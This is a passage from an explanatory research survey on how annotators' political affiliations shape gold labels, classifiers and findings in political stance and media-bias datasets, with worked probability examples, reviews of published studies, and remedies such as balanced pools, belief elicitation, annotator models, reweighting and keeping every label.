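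Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, uses the same test and now gives results with and without the standing instructions that Claude receives on Anthropic's site. Without them, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, a difference of about 46 pairs. The card's account of the test refers only to "a Claude grader" and mentions no human check. Anthropic released successors to both models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). With scores this close to 100%, a further rise would reveal little unless people from both parties also judged the answers even-handed.

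## What annotator politics does to the reliability of a stance dataset

Researchers usually use the gold labels made from annotators' votes, the classifiers trained on those labels, or the findings that come from either, rather than the votes themselves. The effect of annotators' political affiliation can grow, shrink or disappear at each of these steps.

### From single votes to a gold label

Suppose a Republican politician makes a borderline statement about immigration. Each Democratic annotator labels it neutral with probability 0.4, and each Republican annotator with probability 0.6. If annotators are drawn at random from a pool that is 80% Democratic and 20% Republican, the chance that a vote is "neutral" is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. If the proportions are reversed, it is 0.56. The table shows how often a majority vote makes "neutral" the gold label.

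| Votes per statement | 80% Democratic pool | Evenly split pool | 80% Republican pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| 5 | 39% | 50% | 61% |
| 51 | 19% | 50% | 81% |
| 501 | Under 1% | 50% | Over 99% |

Adding annotators removes random noise, but it also brings the gold label closer to the pool's majority view. If a team pays for 51 votes instead of five, its labels will be easier to reproduce with the same pool but will differ more from those of a pool with the opposite politics.

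With only five votes per statement, chance still affects a single statement's gold label more than politics does. If the mostly Democratic pool labelled the statement a second time, the gold label would change 48% of the time. If the mostly Republican pool relabelled it instead, the label would change 52% of the time. The difference between the pools is much clearer in totals. Out of 1,000 such statements, the mostly Democratic pool would label about 389 neutral and the mostly Republican pool about 611. With 51 votes, the difference is also clear for single statements, since the label would change 31% of the time if the same pool relabelled the statement and 69% of the time if the other pool did.

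### When the pool's politics matters little

Majority voting amplifies a partisan gap when the two pools fall on opposite sides of 50%. When a statement is clearer and both pools fall on the same side, an equally wide gap can have little effect. If Democrats call a statement neutral with probability 0.05 and Republicans with probability 0.25, five votes from the mostly Democratic pool produce a neutral label less than 1% of the time, and five from the mostly Republican pool about 7% of the time. With 51 votes, both figures are practically zero, so adding annotators solves the problem in this case.

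Small effects also reduce reliability only slightly. Suppose the probability that an annotator votes neutral is 0.49 in one pool and 0.51 in the other, a gap about as large as the party effect in the climate dataset. With five votes, the label is neutral 49% of the time in the first pool and 51% in the second. Even with 51 votes, the figures are only 47% and 53%.

Finally, a statement may be so ambiguous that Democrats and Republicans each split evenly over how to label it. Its gold label is then random, whatever the political makeup of the annotator pool. This makes the dataset unreliable, but the annotators' politics isn't the cause, so recruiting more Republicans or more Democrats won't help.

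### Why alpha can favour a one-sided pool

Alpha can't reveal a political lean that all the annotators share, and such a lean can even raise alpha. For example, a dataset might contain 40 statements that everyone calls neutral, 40 that everyone says take a stance, and 20 contested ones that Democrats call neutral with probability 0.1 and Republicans with probability 0.9.

An all-Democrat pool and an all-Republican pool would each have an alpha of about 0.93, although their gold labels would differ on nearly all of the contested statements. An evenly split pool would have an alpha of 0.80. A researcher choosing between the three datasets by alpha would therefore reject the evenly split one, even though only that dataset shows the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans.

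### From gold labels to a classifier

A classifier can strengthen the lean further. Suppose it can't tell the borderline statements in the first example apart, and each of its training labels is decided by five votes from the mostly Democratic pool. Since 39% of those labels are "neutral", the classifier will be right most often if it never calls such a statement neutral. A classifier trained on the other pool's labels would call all of them neutral. Each would be right 61% of the time on new labels from its own pool, so the usual test on held-out data wouldn't reveal the difference.

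Few researchers have trained separate classifiers on labels from each political side. Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Hope vs. Hate*. They collected 3,750 YouTube comments on LGBTQ+ news from Fox News, CNN and MSNBC, and had one Democrat, one Republican and one independent label each comment's sentiment towards the LGBTQ+ community as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant. These labels are close to stance labels with a named target.

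The researchers then trained a version of Llama 3 on each group's labels and ran the three models on 150,000 new comments. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each pair of groups and between the models trained on their labels.

| Pair | Annotators | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and independents | 0.477 | 0.670 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.408 | 0.572 |
| Republicans and independents | 0.396 | 0.573 |

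The models agreed with one another more than the people did, probably because each model learned from about 125 annotators, which averaged out their individual differences. The two columns also cover different comments. Averaging did not remove the political difference. Democrats agreed less with Republicans than with independents, and this gap was slightly larger among the models.

This is good evidence that a classifier can reproduce a difference between political groups, but it is less clear what that difference is. No comment had two annotators from the same party, so the study can't measure agreement within a party. If Republicans disagreed more among themselves, both pairs that include Republicans would score low, as they do. Training two models on separate halves of the Republican annotators would show how much of the gap comes from disagreement among Republicans.

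One disputed comment thanks someone for a story that "highlights how messed up the treatment is for Trans people". The Democrat and the independent marked it positive, and the Republican marked it negative. "Treatment" could mean how society treats trans people or the medical care they receive, so both labels are defensible. Politics may have influenced which meaning each annotator noticed first, in which case ambiguity and affiliation both contributed to the disagreement.

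The kappas combine all four labels, so they don't show how much of the gap concerns neutrality. Pofcher's team also compared ready-made language models with each party's labels and reported those results by label. GPT-4o mini, for instance, matched Democrats' labels for 59.6% of the comments and Republicans' for 55.2%. Its F1 for "positive" was 0.72 against Democrats' labels and 0.65 against Republicans', while its F1 for "neutral" was 0.34 and 0.32. The party gap was therefore much smaller for "neutral", but the model identified neutral comments so poorly by either party's labels that there was little room for a large gap.

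#### Related evidence from offensive language

Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues (2023) compared existing classifiers with raters from each political group in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*. On a general set of comments, the classifiers' chance-corrected agreement was 0.23 with Republicans, 0.19 with Democrats and 0.17 with independents. Republicans and Democrats agreed more with each other, at 0.34, than either did with the classifiers.

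On a set about abortion, agreement between Democrats and Republicans fell to 0.05, and the classifiers' agreement with any group was no higher than 0.06. Because the classifiers' labels have so little to do with either party's, the classifiers can hardly be said to favor one party.

Annotators' political lean can also affect their labels for one kind of text much more than for others. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that more conservative raters scored posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. A classifier trained mostly on such raters' labels could have good overall accuracy and still flag too many of these posts. The study measured judgements of offence, so the size of the effect may be different for stance, but a stance dataset could have the same problem with, say, statements about abortion.

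### From labels to a finding

Whether a partisan lean in the labels distorts a finding depends on what the researcher compares. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Democratic or Republican politicians make more neutral statements. The dataset has 1,000 statements from each party, a quarter of them borderline, and the two sets are in fact equally neutral. Annotators label a borderline statement neutral with probability 0.6 if it comes from a politician in their own party and 0.4 if it comes from one in the other party.

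Five votes from the mostly Democratic pool would label about 153 of the 250 borderline Democratic statements neutral, but only 97 of the borderline Republican ones. That is a statistically significant gap of 5.6 percentage points across the full sets. The classifier described above would widen the gap to 25 points by labelling all the borderline Democratic statements neutral and none of the borderline Republican ones. The mostly Republican pool would produce the opposite finding.

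If Democratic annotators were instead stricter about both parties' statements, both parties would lose the same number of neutral labels and the comparison between them would still be valid. A general readiness to see bias therefore distorts comparisons between parties less than leniency or contrast does, though it would still distort an estimate of how much political text is neutral.

Findings can also hold despite labelling errors that are related to politics. In *Stance Detection*, Burnham (2023) used three classifiers to decide whether tweets minimised a threat, then related the labels to the ideology of the people who posted them. The classifiers disagreed more often about tweets by conservatives, but the regression results were similar in direction and size whichever classifier supplied the labels. With all three, the tweets labelled threat-minimising were concentrated at the conservative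 end, a pattern strong enough to remain visible despite some mislabelling. But the classifiers might share errors that this comparison can't detect.

### What recent datasets disclose about their annotators

Dataset papers usually report how many annotators there were and how well they agreed. What they report about the annotators' politics varies widely.

Trivedi and colleagues write that all 14 annotators of their 2026 Hindi dataset "were confirmed to be politically neutral". The first authors interviewed candidate annotators in person about any incentive or inclination towards a party, politician or ideology. The candidates also labelled ten sample articles and discussed them before the final selection.

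The interviews probably kept out open partisans and people with a political job to protect, but they can't establish that the remaining annotators read the news without political bias. Candidates who want the work have a reason to play down their opinions, and the interviewers' own politics affects who seems neutral to them. People who call themselves neutral can still lean to one side, as the uncommitted Stanford students may have. The sample articles may also have favoured candidates who already interpreted the news as the researchers did, which would help explain the high kappa of 0.81.

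Agrawal, Gupta and colleagues (2022), whose earlier Hindi dataset Trivedi and colleagues summarise, took the opposite approach and chose two annotators with opposing political leanings to label articles as for, against or neutral towards the governing party. Their kappa was 0.65. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with 0.81, but the lower figure is more informative about political robustness because agreement between opponents can't come from a shared lean. However, a third person settled their disagreements, so that person's politics could still have decided the contested labels.

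In *Read Between the Lines*, Lia, Dipta and colleagues (2025) chose three graduate students from different fields to annotate a benchmark of 200 Bangla news articles. None of the students had professional ties to the media. The paper describes the mix of fields as a way to bring in several perspectives, but it doesn't report the students' political views, and three people who studied different subjects can easily support the same party. Some of the articles also cover student protests over job quotas and road safety, on which the annotators, as students themselves, may well have shared a view.

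Two of the students labelled every article as leaning towards the government, critical of it or neutral. They disagreed on about 53 of the 200, mostly over whether an article was neutral or critical. The third student decided these cases after a discussion and another look at the "political affiliations of the respective news media". The outlet's affiliation therefore influenced the labels of the articles whose stance was unclear from the text.

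Lia and colleagues then used these labels to judge 28 language models. One article reports conflicting claims by protesters and a student organisation aligned with the government. A model labelled it neutral because it presented both sides, but the gold label was "critical". Lia and colleagues count the answer as an error caused by missing political context, though it could equally be valid disagreement. The paper's finding that models struggle with neutral articles may partly reflect how three students decided which articles were neutral.

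Other recent datasets rely on a few researchers for their labels. For *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, three researchers labelled about 15,000 texts on the war between Israel and Hamas. The paper describes their guidelines, their weekly meetings to resolve disagreements and a kappa of 0.65 to 0.68, but not their views on the conflict. These details support the claim that the three applied the guidelines fairly consistently, but they can't show that supporters of either side would accept the labels. The paper's finding that some models choose "unbiased" too often means that those models chose it more often than these three people did.

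*Visual Indicators* used its three researchers' marks as the answer key for an experiment in which 214 participants looked for biased words in short news statements. Political agreement with a statement was the strongest predictor of finding fewer biased words in it, which fits the leniency explanation. If researchers have the same tendency, an answer key made by three people with similar politics will omit some of the bias on their own side.

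### Labels taken from an outlet's reputation

Some datasets avoid annotators by giving every article the political leaning of the outlet that published it. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) lists 12 datasets of English-language political text from the United States. Seven take their labels from AllSides, and five of those use the label for the outlet rather than one for the individual article.

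Labelling articles with their outlet's existing rating saves work, but the labels inherit any effect of the raters' political affiliation. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about whether CNBC belongs in the Center, for example, yet a dataset that uses the outlet's rating gives every CNBC article the same label. Because so many datasets use the same ratings, good results on several of them aren't necessarily independent evidence that a classifier works.

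Taking labels from an outside source doesn't remove the researchers' judgement. *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2020) took the leanings of 2,190 outlets from the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check. For 468 of them, including Breitbart, the site gave no explicit political label, so the researchers assigned one from its written description.

Outlet labels are especially unsuitable for studying neutrality because an outlet with a clear leaning can publish many neutral articles, as *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) notes of Fox News, *The New York Times* and HuffPost. Articles that are not about politics can also inherit a political leaning from their outlet. When Volf and Simko ran a classifier for political content on one dataset with AllSides labels, it classified only 33% of the articles as political, and they confirmed that most of the others were not.

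#### How often outlet and article labels differ

Estimates of how often an article's leaning differs from its outlet's range from about 3% to more than half. Volf and Simko accept outlet labels partly because Baly and colleagues (2020) found that only 3.11% of individually labelled articles differed from their outlet's leaning. Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets*, warn against assuming that articles follow their outlet or that annotators' own leanings don't affect their labels.

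The treatment of neutral articles explains some of this variation. Park, Mergerson and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, had two doctoral students label political articles without seeing the source. The students' labels matched the outlets' labels for 631 of 662 articles (95%). But the researchers had already removed 104 neutral articles, and the 662 also exclude 44 articles from CNN and NPR. The students had labelled all 44 liberal or conservative, while the researchers classed both outlets as centre.

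With these articles included and "neutral" as a third label, the match would be between 78% and 91%, depending on how many of the neutral articles came from CNN and NPR. Even this range may be too high for ordinary news, because the sample included many strongly partisan sources, such as Infowars and Palmer Report.

Park and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison of 460 articles on gun policy and immigration, which did include a neutral label. More than half of the articles had a different label from their outlet. Five crowd workers rated each article, so some of the mismatch may reflect the workers' errors or politics.

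#### What outlet labels do to a finding

In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 3,033 articles that two expert raters and a research assistant had scored from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing). They then used it to score about a million articles from some 100 American outlets. About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet.

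On Facebook, the gap between the average slant of the articles Democrats read and those Republicans read was 53% larger when measured with article scores than with outlet averages, because readers from the two parties tend to choose different articles even within one outlet. A researcher with only outlet labels would have substantially underestimated this gap.

The article scores still depend on how three people read the news. Reassuringly, they correlate at 0.83 with the scores that Ad Fontes Media's politically mixed panels gave to some of the same articles. If the three raters placed every article slightly too far to the left or right, the correlation wouldn't show it, but the gap between the two parties' reading wouldn't change either. Leniency towards one side's articles would pull that side's scores towards the centre and make the two parties' reading look more alike than it is.

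## Ways to reduce or record the effect

Open recruitment tends to produce a one-sided pool. Duan, Ho and Yin (2020) recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk for *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?* and got 988 liberals and 516 conservatives. The most direct remedy is to recruit each party separately until both quotas are full. This takes longer, and a recruitment site's record of someone's politics can be wrong. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024) recruited Democrats and Republicans through separate links for *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* and had to exclude 102 people who then reported a different affiliation.

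A balanced annotator pool removes the political tilt from a dataset's totals but doesn't resolve disagreement over contested statements. In the first example from the last section, an evenly split pool labels a borderline statement neutral half the time, however many people vote. Researchers also have to balance the pool by political affiliation specifically. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for instance, reports its annotators' political orientation but balances its samples only by age, gender and ethnicity.

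Matching the annotator pool to the population may not be enough for a small group. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used 16,221 Americans' judgements of online comments to simulate moderation teams with different memberships, and measured how much of the toxicity each group perceived would be removed. When one randomly chosen rater decided each comment, lesbian, gay and bisexual users were worse off than others until they made up about 40% of the pool. When a majority of five decided, they had to make up about 70%, because voting suppresses minority views. The simulations didn't vary party, but the same arithmetic would apply to a small political group.

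Hiding party names is easier than changing the annotator pool. In van der Velden's experiment, it slightly reduced over-reading but did not change the effect of ideological distance, so it mainly keeps a party's reputation from influencing labels. It also removes information that annotators may need if the dataset is meant to record the writer's stance as well as the text's.

### Pairing annotators with different politics

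In *PairWise*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues describe a website where two workers label the same social media posts at the same time. Each sees the other's answers, mouse movements and political orientation. The idea comes from psychological research on accountability, which suggests that people judge more carefully when they know who is watching and accept that person's right to hold them to account. The paper outlines an experiment in progress and gives no results.

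In a later study without live pairing, some of the same researchers had 468 workers decide separately whether posts from Russian influence accounts were political, then combined the answers of two or three people (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023, *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*). Majority voting did not improve on single workers. Under a "one-yes" rule, where a post counts as political if anyone in the team says so, the odds of a correct label were more than twice as high for politically mixed teams as for politically uniform ones.

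That result needs caution. For any given team, the one-yes rule flags every post that a majority vote would flag and usually some others. If it finds no more political posts, those extra posts are all false alarms. With the simpler of two sets of instructions, both rules found 41% of the political posts, yet 88% of the posts flagged under one-yes were political, compared with 75% under majority vote. The two analyses may have covered different teams, but that would have to explain a large gap. The sample size is also puzzling, because the researchers hired 627 people and excluded 190 who withheld consent, which leaves 437, but they analysed 468.

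For neutrality, a one-yes rule would label a statement non-neutral if an annotator from either party called it non-neutral. If a Democrat calls a borderline statement neutral with probability 0.4 and a Republican does so with probability 0.6, and they judge independently, both will call it neutral only 24% of the time. The label would no longer depend on which party has more annotators, but fewer statements would be labeled neutral.

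Duan and colleagues had pairs of workers sort political statements into facts and opinions, see each other's answers, talk for up to two minutes and then answer again separately. Accuracy did not differ significantly among people who worked alone, with someone of similar politics or with someone of different politics (p = 0.193). Only 47 pairs were politically mixed, and pairs exchanged fewer than three messages per statement on average, so the experiment is weak evidence about longer discussion.

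Labeling in larger groups may reduce partisan disagreement. Briefly's *Working in groups can help Republicans and Democrats agree* reports that Centola and Guilbeault found near-perfect agreement when people of mixed politics classified controversial content in groups, compared with 38% among people working alone. This agreement is reassuring only if separate groups arrive at the same labels, since members of a group can agree by conforming.

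Showing annotators their partner's politics, as PairWise does, may even be counterproductive. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to write notes on misleading posts, first alone and then in pairs. On a scale from 0 to 10, experts rated the joint notes 0.76 points more helpful than the individual ones when partners didn't know each other's party, but only 0.16 points more helpful when they did. Writing a note is a different task from choosing a label, but these results give no reason to tell annotators their partner's party. Any discussion also makes the final labels depend on one another, so researchers should keep the labels people chose beforehand.

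### Asking annotators to predict other people's answers

Belief elicitation leaves the pool alone and changes the question. Annotators first judge a text themselves and then predict how a described group of people judged it on average. The dataset uses the predictions. The hope is that people know roughly how others differ from them and will correct for it. (One of the remedies that Hube's team tested, asking workers how most people would label a statement, relies on a similar idea.)

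Jakobsen and colleagues tested this on 1,590 Democrats and Republicans. Participants read short statements on topics such as abortion and gun control and rated each one on a slider from 0 (definitely not an argument) to 1 (definitely an argument). In the first experiment, they then gave a range they thought would contain the average answer of about 1,000 people, half from each party. In the second, they gave separate ranges for Democrats and Republicans. The researchers took the midpoint of each range and, in the second experiment, averaged the two midpoints. The table shows the median answers to the four statements used in both experiments.

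| Experiment and statements | Democrats' judgement | Republicans' judgement | Democrats' prediction | Republicans' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Democratic statements | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| First, Republican statements | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Second, Democratic statements | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Second, Republican statements | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

In the first experiment, the gap between the parties fell from 0.15 to 0.02 on Democratic statements and from 0.14 to 0.01 on Republican ones. Half of the participants could earn a bonus for giving a narrow range that contained the true average, but the bonus made no notable difference, so researchers can probably omit it.

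A smaller gap isn't enough to show that the method works, because people who always answered 0.5 would have no gap. All the median predictions lie between 0.50 and 0.56. This is accurate for the Republican statements, which had an average judgement of about 0.50 in the first experiment, but too low for the Democratic statements, which had an average judgement of about 0.67 and an average prediction of about 0.57. In the second experiment, participants' predictions for the two parties moved in opposite directions, so they weren't simply choosing the middle of the slider. But they exaggerated how far apart the parties were, particularly by expecting Republicans to be more dismissive of Democratic statements than Republicans were. Even Republicans made this mistake. Their median judgement of those statements was 0.63, but they predicted an average of 0.54.

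Predictions can still be useful in small samples, because they vary much less from person to person than judgements do. Jakobsen and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 1 to 50 annotators and checked whether the average prediction or the average judgement was closer to the average for all participants. Predictions were closer with fewer than 19 annotators per statement, or up to about 40 if all the annotators came from one party. Most datasets use five or fewer. Adding annotators reduces random variation but not a shared mistake, so judgements become more accurate than predictions once the sample is large enough. For example, if judgements have a standard deviation of 0.30 and no systematic error, while predictions have a standard deviation of 0.15 but are 0.06 too low on average, predictions will be closer to the truth with up to 18 annotators.

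The test used only those statements, from an initial 14, that had divided the parties in a pilot study, so the results don't show what happens with ordinary text. The task was also to recognise arguments, not to judge neutrality. On a scale from "against" to "for", the middle means neutral, so predictions pulled towards the middle would create false neutral labels. It would be safer to ask annotators what share of each party would call the statement neutral. Each annotator has to answer at least two questions per text, and the researchers must know in advance which division matters, because people can't correct for a difference that nobody mentions.

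### Models that correct for individual annotators

Statistical models can replace the majority vote with one that gives some annotators more weight than others. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed theirs to deal with paid workers who click through a task without reading. The model assumes that each annotator gives the true label with probability θ, the annotator's trustworthiness score. Otherwise the annotator ignores the text and picks a label out of personal habit, such as nearly always choosing the first option. The true labels and the scores are both unknown at the start, so the program alternates between estimating each. It infers the labels, giving more weight to annotators with higher scores, then updates the scores from those labels and repeats.

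MACE works well against spammers. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it recovered 93% of the expert labels, compared with 90% for majority vote. Researchers still use it as a baseline, as in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026).

Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability can't correct a bias that most of the pool shares. Suppose four Democrats and one Republican label 100 statements. They agree on 80, and on the other 20 all the Democrats choose "neutral" and the Republican doesn't. Under the model, the best explanation for these labels is that the Democrats are always right and the Republican is unreliable. The 20 contested statements therefore get the Democrats' label, and the Republican's vote counts for less on all other statements. With four Republicans and one Democrat, the result would be reversed.

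The model also cannot represent partisan labeling, because it treats an annotator's habits as the same for every text. It can describe someone who overuses "neutral", but not someone who applies it more readily to one party's statements than to the other's. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that the model learns only biases unrelated to the correct label.

#### The attention model for the climate dataset

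Luo and colleagues wrote a variant of MACE to produce the final labels of the Global Warming Stance Dataset. They assumed that annotators are always somewhat influenced by their biases, but to different degrees. For each possible label, an annotator's answer depends on a score:

score = v × q + (1 − v) × w

Here *q* is the statement's tendency towards that label, and *w* is the annotator's bias towards it. The annotator's attention, *v*, ranges from 0, where they respond only to their own bias, to 1, where they respond only to the statement. The softmax function turns the scores for "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" into probabilities that add up to 1.

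The model treats the three labels as unordered, which suits ambiguous text. If half of the annotators read a sentence as "agree" and half as "disagree", an ordered scale might place it in the middle, as neutral. This model can represent both stances as likely and neutrality as unlikely.

A shared bias still ends up in the label. Suppose every annotator has *v* = 0.5 and a bias of 1 towards "neutral", and a statement's own tendency towards "neutral" is 0. The score is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the annotators had no bias and the statement's tendency were 1, so the answers can't distinguish the two cases. The model favours the second because it assumes annotators' biases centre on zero. It also takes its starting values for the statements from the pool's overall use of each label, which already includes the bias. In practice, the model and MACE agreed on about 97% of the items.

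#### Filtering out annotators who disagree

Some projects use scores like θ to remove annotators altogether. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested MACE and two other scoring methods on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers. The methods often removed honest people who disagreed with the majority. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of choosing at random. With every method, removing more than about 5% of annotators moved the average label away from the genuine annotators' average.

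In a pool that is 20% Republican, some of the honest dissenters are likely to be Republicans, so strictly filtering out annotators who disagree with the majority could make the pool more one-sided. Removing annotators also makes a dataset look better than it is because, as Hovy and colleagues point out, dropping the person who disagrees most always raises agreement, until only one annotator is left.

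### Weighting labels by party

Weighting can correct a shared lean because it uses each party's share of the target population, which the labels don't contain. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies this method from opinion polling. Each annotator's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the annotator pool. The method then copies labels in proportion to the weights so that ordinary training software can use them.

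If the pool is 80% Democratic and the target is an even split, Democrats get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and Republicans 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, so each Republican label counts four times as much as each Democratic one. This weighting raises the expected share of neutral votes on the last section's borderline statement from 44% to 50%.

The correction makes the result less precise. The standard measure is the effective sample size:

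effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Weighting a pool of 80 Democrats and 20 Republicans so that each party counts equally reduces its effective sample size to 100² ÷ 156.25 = 64, so the weighted pool gives about as much information as an unweighted pool of 64. The loss matters more for single statements. If five annotators drawn at random from this pool label each statement, about a third of the statements will have no Republican label to weight. When a statement has exactly one Republican label, that label counts as much as the four Democratic labels combined. Weighting is therefore better suited to estimating how much neutral text a collection contains than to deciding which statements are neutral.

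Weighting also relies on the Republicans in the pool resembling those outside it. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) states that differences within a group remain after weighting, and cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias. A paper on survey-weighting software, *balance* (2023), notes that splitting the groups further, for example into conservative men and conservative women, helps only if each smaller group has enough people.

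Researchers who balance annotators by political affiliation have to choose which mix to aim for. An even split between Democrats and Republicans leaves out independents, while matching all adults gives weight to people who rarely follow politics. A third option is to match the readers of the outlet under study. These choices can lead to different neutrality labels for the same statement, and the labels can't show which choice is right.

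### Keeping every label

A dataset can publish every annotator's label, along with some information about the annotator, instead of correcting the gold label. Users can then compare labels across parties, choose their own weights or train on the share of votes for each label. Luo and colleagues found that training on label probabilities instead of single labels improved their classifier's accuracy by about two percentage points.

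Training on vote shares also prevents the amplification described in the last section, although the model's output still reflects the pool's lean. A model trained on the mostly Democratic pool's vote shares would give a borderline statement a 44% chance of being neutral, while a classifier trained on majority labels might never label it neutral.

Datasets that publish annotators' backgrounds don't always include politics. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) describes POPQUORN, which has 45,000 labels from 1,484 people and records their gender, race, age, occupation and education. Its creators built it to study how people's backgrounds affect their labels, but they removed annotators with low scores on MACE, which estimates annotators' reliability.

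#### Grouping annotators by how they label

Annotators from the same party may label differently, so *Voices in a Crowd* groups labels without using party. The researchers trained a model to predict each label from the text and the annotator's identity number. They then clustered the model's internal representations of each annotator reading each text. They checked the annotators' politics, age and education only after clustering.

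In the media-bias dataset *MBIC*, the best version of the clustering produced 19 groups of annotators. Their separation score was 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, just above the 0.5 that the researchers treat as adequate. In seven groups, the political mix differed noticeably from that of the whole pool. The other 12 could reflect viewpoints that cut across party, which a comparison of Democrats and Republicans would miss.

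The political finding, however, depends on how the researchers compressed the data before clustering. They tried two methods, which gave almost the same separation score, but 37% of the clusters had an unusual political mix with one method and only 15% with the other. Clustering therefore seems more useful for finding disagreements that nobody had thought to look for than for measuring the effect of affiliation.

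#### Predicting each group's view

Sirotkina's study of political images predicts how different groups will react to an image that nobody has rated, using a separate classifier for each comparison, such as Democrats against Republicans. Counting only the harder of the two possible answers, the classifiers were right on new images 69% of the time for party and 79% for ideology. They did little better than guessing for education, age and other social traits.

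Sirotkina considered training a single model on the full spread of ratings but rejected the idea. The spread shows that people disagree, but not who disagrees with whom. An image that divides Democrats and Republicans can have the same spread as one that divides young and old people.

Applied to stance, this approach could estimate, for example, that 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats would call a statement neutral. The main obstacle is the cost of collecting enough labels. Sirotkina's classifiers learned from about 82,000 ratings, or 65 per image. The climate dataset has eight labels per statement, with fewer than two on average from Republicans. Labelling all of its statements 65 times would take about eight times as many labels as Luo and colleagues collected. The image ratings also measured people's attitudes, which differ by party far more than stance labels do, so a stance classifier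 would have a weaker pattern to learn.

### The dispute over single labels

These remedies have different goals. MACE estimates one true label for each text, belief elicitation and weighting estimate a population's average, and group-specific prediction gives each group its own answer instead of a common one. Sirotkina describes the disagreement with terms from Cabitza and colleagues (2023). Under weak perspectivism, researchers accept that annotators differ, and may trust some more than others, but still publish one label. Under strong perspectivism, they keep all the labels and treat their distribution as the result.

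Supporters of strong perspectivism, which preserves every annotator's label, argue that a single label favours the largest group in the pool while looking objective. Critics argue that some labels are simply wrong, and that a dataset preserving them all can present carelessness or prejudice as a point of view. Sirotkina acknowledges both risks and assigns single labels to factual coding, such as whether a bill passed, and distributions of labels to evaluative tasks, such as sentiment, tone and framing.

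Stance can fall on both sides of that division, because the same dataset can contain clear statements, which have one correct label, and underspecified ones, which allow several readings under a lenient definition of stance. Researchers may therefore have to choose separately for each statement.

If Republicans call a statement neutral more often than Democrats do, repeating the labeling with a new sample from each party can test whether the gap comes from carelessness. If the same gap appears again, carelessness isn't the cause, but the gap could still reflect a shared mistake. Only a definition of "neutral" can distinguish a shared mistake from a legitimate reading, and partisans may disagree about the definition too.

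Some uses of a label distribution still require a yes-or-no decision. A researcher can count neutral statements by adding up the probabilities, without choosing a label for each one. But a company deciding whether to show a warning on a post must choose a cutoff. Publishing the distribution lets other people see how close the decision was.

### Privacy

Almost all of these remedies require researchers to know annotators' politics, which Jakobsen and colleagues class as sensitive personal data. They asked annotators for consent to share their answers, released the answers without names and obtained ethics approval.

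Removing names may not keep annotators anonymous if a dataset includes many other details about them. Luo and colleagues asked annotators for their age, gender, education, party, state of residence and opinions on global warming. Someone who knew that a coworker had done the task might recognise them if only one annotator was an older Republican with a degree living in a small state. Researchers can lower this risk by grouping the details into broad categories, or by releasing only the number of Democrats and Republicans who chose each label for each statement. These totals are enough to compare or reweight the parties, but not to fit a model with a term for each annotator.

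Some annotators will also decline to state their party. The researchers who reused POPQUORN left out labels from annotators who withheld background information. If people on one side of politics are more likely to decline, leaving out the labels of those who do makes the remaining pool less representative.

Inferring annotators' viewpoints from their past labels, as Community Notes does, removes the need to ask about their politics. It still raises a privacy problem, because it can produce a political profile of someone who never agreed to disclose one. PairWise reduces workers' privacy in a different way, by showing their politics to a stranger while they work.
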